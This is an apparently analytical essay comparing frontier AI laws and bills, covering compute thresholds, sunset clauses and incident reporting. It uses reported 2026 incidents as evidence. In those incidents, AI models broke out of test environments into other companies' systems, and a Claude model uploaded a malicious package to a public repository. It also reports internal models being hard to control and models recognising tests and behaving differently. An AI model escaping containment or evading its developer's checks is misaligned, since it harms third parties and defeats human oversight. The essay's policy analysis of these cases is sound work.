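One reading is that the evidence arrived in time. The break-ins fell far short of a catastrophe. They happened at several companies within a few months, so officials could see that the problem was wider than one careless team. They revealed a testing fault that engineers can fix and a tendency in the models that researchers can study. Government testers in Britain reported a further incident, so the public did not depend entirely on the developers for information. The September accord followed Anthropic's last disclosure by 20 days, although that doesn't prove that the incidents caused it. A rule written in 2023 would probably have focused on other dangers and might not have covered sealing off a test environment.

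The other reading is that the evidence came only after models had entered the systems of companies that had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Most of the public record comes from the developers, who chose what to publish and interpreted their own models' behaviour. California has required developers to report certain serious incidents since January 2026, but no general federal law does. A developer that found a similar break-in and kept quiet might never have been caught. The incidents were mild partly by luck, since the same mistake with a more capable model or a more sensitive target could have done far more damage.

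The two readings fit different kinds of failure. A model that breaks into someone else's computer leaves a victim who may notice, so evidence of the failure will often surface while the damage is still small. A failure inside the company has no outside victim to report it. On 24 November 2026 *Axios* reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at the two companies doubt that their strongest internal models can be released safely. According to the report, both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and tests have shown the internal models to be hard to contain or control. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back.

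This is a report of what some staff believe, and outsiders cannot tell how many share the view or whether they are right. But it shows a gap in regulating only the products that companies sell. Staff at the companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An agency that rules on products when they go on sale would never see such a model, and no customer could sue over it. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

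The facts are now concrete enough for a decision, but almost nobody has a duty to make one. No general federal law requires a developer to ask permission before training a model or using it in-house, so no official has an application to decide. The federal hacking statute fits poorly because it mostly punishes intentional break-ins, and the testers thought they had isolated the models. A company that suffered a break-in could sue for negligence, but it would probably settle, and the case would concern its own losses.

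One lawsuit does raise the broad question directly. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, as the *Claims Journal* reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws on unfair business practices, and they quote company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. A judge could resolve the suit on any of several narrow grounds, such as that the nonprofits have not suffered the kind of injury needed to sue. Most judges would probably do so, since the alternative is to decide the future of an industry under a law that covers business practices in general.

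The auditors due by the end of December may put the question in a more useful form. If one of them reports in 2027 that a developer can't reliably control its best internal model, officials would have a specific finding about a specific model from a named company. But because the accord is voluntary, they would still have to ask the company what it intended to do.

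## AI statutes and bills compared by how much they settle in advance

If an auditor reports in 2027 that a developer can't control its best model, US officials will probably need a statute to act on the finding without the developer's agreement. Legislators have written or proposed many such laws, which differ in how much they decide before any finding.

How much a law settles in advance is separate from how strict it is. A law that bans the sale of any AI model without a licence is very strict, but it leaves the decision on each model until that model exists. A law that forbids any agency to set safety standards imposes almost no requirements on developers, yet it settles who may change the rules for years to come.

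### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, settles more in advance than any other law or bill discussed here. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It also lists high-risk uses, including software that screens job applicants, marks exams or assesses borrowers. It requires the makers of these systems to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. It places light duties or none on most other uses.

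A list like this depends on its drafters' guesses about which uses could cause harm. It covers a tool that assesses a florist's creditworthiness for a loan, but probably not an agent that pays her invoices and could empty her account, because paying invoices isn't on the list.

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal regulated uses, so it had no rules for general-purpose models, which have no single use. In 2023 the EU "scrambled to modify" the text, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. That November, France, Germany and Italy pushed for codes of conduct instead of binding duties, but the final deal imposed duties on all developers of general-purpose models and heavier ones on developers of models with "systemic risk". Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the dangers they find, guard against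 theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break them.

This history supports Dickinson's doubts about foresight, since the drafters missed the most important development in their field. They could correct the omission fairly easily only because the EU legislates slowly and had not yet passed the law. The late addition settles less than the rest of the Act. It states general duties and leaves the detail to a code of practice, which outside experts drafted in under a year with comments from companies and researchers. A company may follow the code or show that it complies in another way.

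The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards for complying with them weren't ready, so in 2026 the EU postponed the duties. Those for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside products with their own safety laws, such as toys and lifts, start on 2 August 2028. The same amendment banned tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent, after a scandal over such images early in the year.

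The EU can amend a broad AI law within months, but it amended the high-risk rules before anyone had seen them work. Companies that had prepared for the rules to apply in 2026 had spent money sooner than they needed to. The rules for the listed uses will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission drafted them.

### Three federal bills

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act. The Institute for Law & AI reports that Trahan decided to support it after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. In July, the two introduced the part on frontier AI as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has since revised. Two rival proposals followed in December. Targeted News Service dates the draft text of the SAFE AI Act to 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced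 the MONITOR Act a day later.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Congress has passed none of them, and any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

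The MONITOR Act would make a wide decision, because it would bar all developers from releasing an advanced model without approval. Each approval would still be a narrow decision about one model, like the FDA's approval of a heart valve. Independent organisations would evaluate the models.

Some people think the government already licenses models informally. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that a framework the administration finalised in August but did not publish is voluntary "in name only". Hashim and colleagues likewise think MONITOR would formalise current practice. No general statute lets officials refuse a release, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill may not feel free to say no. If they are right, MONITOR would change less than it seems, but it would let the public see the rules and courts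 review the refusals. Dickinson's complaint about informal enforcement would then support the bill, although he would be unlikely to welcome a licensing system.

The SAFE AI Act draft is stricter. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release, so the law would also cover models that are never released. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", which is close to Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive cap.

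The draft leaves the content of those standards and bounds for later. Supporters can therefore agree on the bill without agreeing on how safe a model has to be, but a developer reading it today can't tell what it will require. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), one of the bill's sponsors calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

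The FRONTIER Act prescribes the least of the three. Developers would write safety frameworks, have licensed outside organisations check them, and report serious incidents. The bill contains no binding federal safety standards, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the July version, calls it "a visibility bill at heart". A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to finish each of three sets of rules, including one on the minimum content of a framework (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). That schedule looks optimistic given how long federal rules usually take.

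### California and New York

Before California passed a narrow AI law, its legislature approved a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill would have required safeguards and outside audits and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but wrote in his veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting (quoted in California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

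The replacement, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. According to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*, developers must review the framework every year, publish a report with each new or modified frontier model, and disclose critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. The law doesn't specify what a good framework contains. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that the law only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with the risks.

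Under SB 53, a company could in principle comply by publishing a framework saying that it does very little. But it must follow the framework it publishes, so the law gives legal force to promises that were previously voluntary. As in the FTC's early privacy cases, a developer can lower its legal risk by promising less.

New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores sponsored, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's first version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, and it creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

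### The bill Anthropic circulated

The draft that Politico published in October 2026 is hard to place on a scale from wide to narrow. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

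The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for the order. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. It would have to consider how the order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the bill doesn't require the court to consider the harm of denying the order.

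There is a reasonable case for involving a court. Anthropic learned from the dispute over the Defense Department's supply chain label that an agency can use its power in a way a court won't accept. A judge who hears evidence about one model is also making a very narrow decision.

The word "imminent" causes more difficulty. Suppose testers estimate a 5% chance that a model will help someone do $100 billion of damage over the next two years. The expected loss is $5 billion, five times the bill's threshold, but a judge could easily find that the risk is not imminent. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment, so if they notice a danger halfway through a long assessment, the 72 hours might not begin until they finish. Under deep uncertainty, a rule that makes the government prove its case first usually keeps the model on the market.

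The bill would also settle who can make later decisions. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models. States could not apply their own frontier AI laws, and state legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Only Congress could strengthen the rules. The bill would thus close off more later choices than SAFE, even though it demands much less of developers.

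Hashim says the draft has good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. Anthropic calls its proposals sensible policies that Congress should act on, but has promised to rewrite the wording on state laws.

| Law or bill | Settles now | Leaves for later | Who decides later | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Banned uses, high-risk uses, duties for general-purpose models | Technical standards; which models pose systemic risk | The Commission and standards bodies | Partly in application |
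| MONITOR Act | No release without approval | Whether each model may go on sale | A federal regulator | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testing inside companies; liability | The safety standards and any limits on growth | A federal regulator | Draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Frameworks, outside checks, incident reports | What a framework must contain | A federal regulator | Introduced, then revised |
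| RAISE Act | Published frameworks; reports within 72 hours | Whether any model is too dangerous | Mainly the state legislature | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| SB 53 | Published frameworks; reports within 15 days | Whether any model is too dangerous | The state legislature | In force |
| Anthropic's draft | Only a federal court may block a model | Very little | Congress | Circulated |

### Counting computation

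These laws need a way to pick out the most capable models, and most of them start from the number of arithmetic operations a developer used in training. A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and it learns from text that developers cut into word fragments, called tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in about six operations. Two of them help to predict the next token, and four help to work out how the parameter should change. This gives a simple estimate:

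training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ training operations. A developer can also estimate the total from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time and by the operations each chip performs per second. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 30,000 chips need about 96 days to reach 10²⁶.

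President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations used in training. California and the FRONTIER Act use the same number. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵, so Llama 3.1 exceeds the EU's threshold but not California's. The laws also differ slightly in which computation they count. California adds later fine-tuning to the original training run, while the EU's explanatory text also includes computation used to generate artificial training data.

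A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today could be matched in 32 months with about 6 × 10²⁴, which is below even the European threshold. The threshold can therefore miss dangerous models, and it can also catch harmless ones, because companies spend more on training each year and ordinary models come to exceed it.

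The count also leaves out the computation a model uses while answering questions, although many recent models do much better when they use more of it. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which gives the small one some of the large one's ability without most of the operations.

Even so, a compute threshold is practical because a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. The threshold works reasonably well as a first filter, provided that someone can change it or add models that fall below it.

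Legislators often add a financial threshold. California's fullest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June federal draft would have exempted anyone with less than $50 million altogether. Such thresholds spare small companies the compliance costs that badly hurt app developers under the GDPR, but they also exempt a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply.

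### Letting a law expire, or delaying its start

The two best-known American proposals for a sunset clause in frontier AI law would apply it to a ban on state regulation. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a model statute, combines transparency duties with a three-year "national learning period" that would rely mostly on the common law. The Great American AI Act draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, said that this would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

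In theory, states would regain their powers after three years with much better evidence, but the industry would also have grown for three years by the time Congress debated whether to extend the ban. A sunset clause on a safety rule carries the opposite danger, because a rule that works well can lapse during a legislative deadlock.

A sunset clause can also fail because legislators renew the law out of habit, as they did with the Locomotive Act. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission's power to update important parts of the law lasts five years, then renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the member states object. There is a good reason for this, since if the power lapsed, the Commission could no longer update the computation threshold, which would become obsolete. But when a legislature seldom acts, the default will usually be the policy, so whether a power lapses or renews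 by default matters more than its end date.

A sunrise clause delays a duty until stated conditions hold. In November 2025 the Commission proposed one for the high-risk rules, which would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that the necessary standards were available, and no later than a set date. This addressed a real problem, because companies can't follow standards that haven't been written. But companies couldn't have known when to be ready, and anyone who slowed down the standards would have delayed the law, including the regulated companies, whose engineers sit on the committees that write them. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead.

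The SAFE draft uses a simpler delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most duties would start after 18 months, longer than models took to master FrontierMath Tier 4. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem. But a regulator needs time to hire evaluators, so the better remedy may be to start only a few simple duties early, as the draft does with its emergency powers.

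### Reviews and delegated decisions

The EU AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses need changing. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must report each year on whether SB 53's definitions still make sense. Scheduled reviews ensure that someone examines the law, but not that anyone acts on the findings. In California, only the Legislature can change the threshold. The biggest revision of the EU Act so far came from a separate political push to reduce the burden on business, before the high-risk rules had produced any results to review.

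Delegation is faster than legislation because an agency can make the change itself. The European Commission can alter the 10²⁵ threshold by a measure that takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object, and it can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. In the United States, after *Loper Bright* and *West Virginia v. EPA*, a bill should grant such a power explicitly.

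An agency with the power to regulate may still lack the staff to do it. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an article on the July version, points out that the earlier draft would have authorised $100 million a year for its regulator and allowed higher pay for technical experts. The July version gave nearly all the work to a new Under Secretary but did little more to set up the post than define it.

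OpenAI's proposed framework for federal regulation would be especially vulnerable to staff shortages. It would require a government evaluation before release, but the evaluator couldn't block the model, and the developer could release it if the evaluator missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that the requirement would bind only as far as the agency could keep up. A developer could strain the agency by submitting five models in the same week. If a missed deadline blocked the release instead, a slow agency would hold back good models, as the FDA held back coronavirus tests in February 2020.

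### Triggers based on what a model can do

Training computation is an indirect measure of a model's abilities, so some legislators would rather define covered models by ability. A Senate bill from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. That definition wouldn't become outdated as training becomes more efficient.

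A model's abilities are hard to measure. A test can show that a model has an ability, but a poor result doesn't show that it lacks one, because the testers may have prompted it badly or the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently. People also find new abilities after release by giving a model better tools. The words "could be modified" deal with this by covering abilities that nobody has yet brought out, but they make it almost impossible for a developer to prove that its model falls outside the law.

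SAFE's bounds on the growth of capabilities would require a way to measure that growth. FrontierMath Tier 4 is no longer much use for this because the best model has almost no room left to improve. A regulator would have to keep replacing its tests, and developers would argue over each new one. The most workable arrangement is probably to use the amount of computation to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide what the developer must do next.

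### Preparatory measures and the definition of an incident

Several bills would mainly prepare the government to act later. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create a federal testing programme to give Congress "empirical data, lessons, and insights" for later oversight. Officials would then have to submit a plan recommending standards and licensing requirements based on the results. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which the Office of Rep. George Whitesides supports, would have the government track how far AI systems do AI research by themselves. Another bill would require companies to be able to shut their models down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A shutdown would not affect copies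 of a model that other people had already downloaded.

Incident reporting is the preparatory measure legislators have adopted most often, and its usefulness depends on what counts as an incident. In one of the tests that went wrong in 2026, a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to a public repository. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer can count without injury, but Anthropic found no attempt by the model to hide what had happened. California law therefore probably didn't require Anthropic to report the upload.

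The June federal draft didn't require actual harm, but it left out deception. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, covers loss of control even when it causes no injury. It also covers deception that subverts a developer's controls and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it, which is sensible because testers routinely run such evaluations. Lawyers could still dispute whether engineers had lost control of a model that was carrying out the task they had set.

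The scope of the European duty is open to dispute on two points. A serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly" leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Nobody has settled how long a chain of causes "indirectly" allows. The Act also exempts testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". A test that engineers wrongly believed they had sealed off could fit either description. Companies that follow the code of practice promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, which would cover some of these cases, but the code is voluntary and Meta refused to sign it.

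A very wide definition would also fail. If two million payment agents each paid one invoice wrongly a year, a duty to report every error would produce almost 5,500 reports a day, and the agency might overlook an important one. The agency could instead ask for monthly totals of ordinary errors and a prompt report of anything new, such as several agents failing in the same way on the same day.

### Objections from both sides

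The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group sceptical of regulation, wants governments to apply existing law to harms that occur and avoid special rules for AI harms that may never happen. Its founder, Geoffrey Manne, and the law professor Joshua Wright made a related argument about antitrust in 2010. They said competitors tend to erode the damage when a court wrongly allows a business practice, but the loss from wrongly forbidding a useful new one can last because nobody sees what they are missing.

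That argument is strong for ordinary products, because rivals will take customers from a payment agent that is overpriced or clumsy. But competition doesn't repair the damage from a biological weapon, and it may push developers to release models sooner. Forbearance also depends on existing law covering the problem, but most of the break-ins of 2026 were covered by neither the hacking statute nor negligence law.

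Supporters of forbearance can also object to preparatory measures. Courts may come to judge every developer by a published framework, including those whose models work differently, and auditors will then defend that framework. Legislators may mistake disclosure for safety, as Thomas Leary feared when the FTC counted privacy notices. These are good reasons to keep reporting duties few and to check whether anyone uses the reports.

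Other critics think reporting duties are too weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants binding standards, independent checks that developers meet them, and a clear procedure for pausing a model that seriously endangers the public. Under California's SB 53, for example, the Office of Emergency Services could not order a shutdown even if a developer reported that it had lost control of a model. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the law's fullest duties.

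In the worked example on option value, a reporting duty was worthwhile only if it made later action more likely. California's SB 53 supplies information without giving anyone the power to act on it, so its value depends on whether legislators respond. Some have so far, with New York rewriting its bill to resemble SB 53 and federal drafters borrowing many of SB 53's terms. The FRONTIER Act adds emergency orders to its reports, so at least one official can act on them.

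A bill can also borrow a number from another law and use it for a purpose it wasn't written for. SB 53 uses 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage to define the risks that a developer must write about. Anthropic's draft uses almost the same figures to define when the government may intervene. Under the draft, California's threshold for disclosure would become a federal minimum level of danger, below which nobody could block a model.
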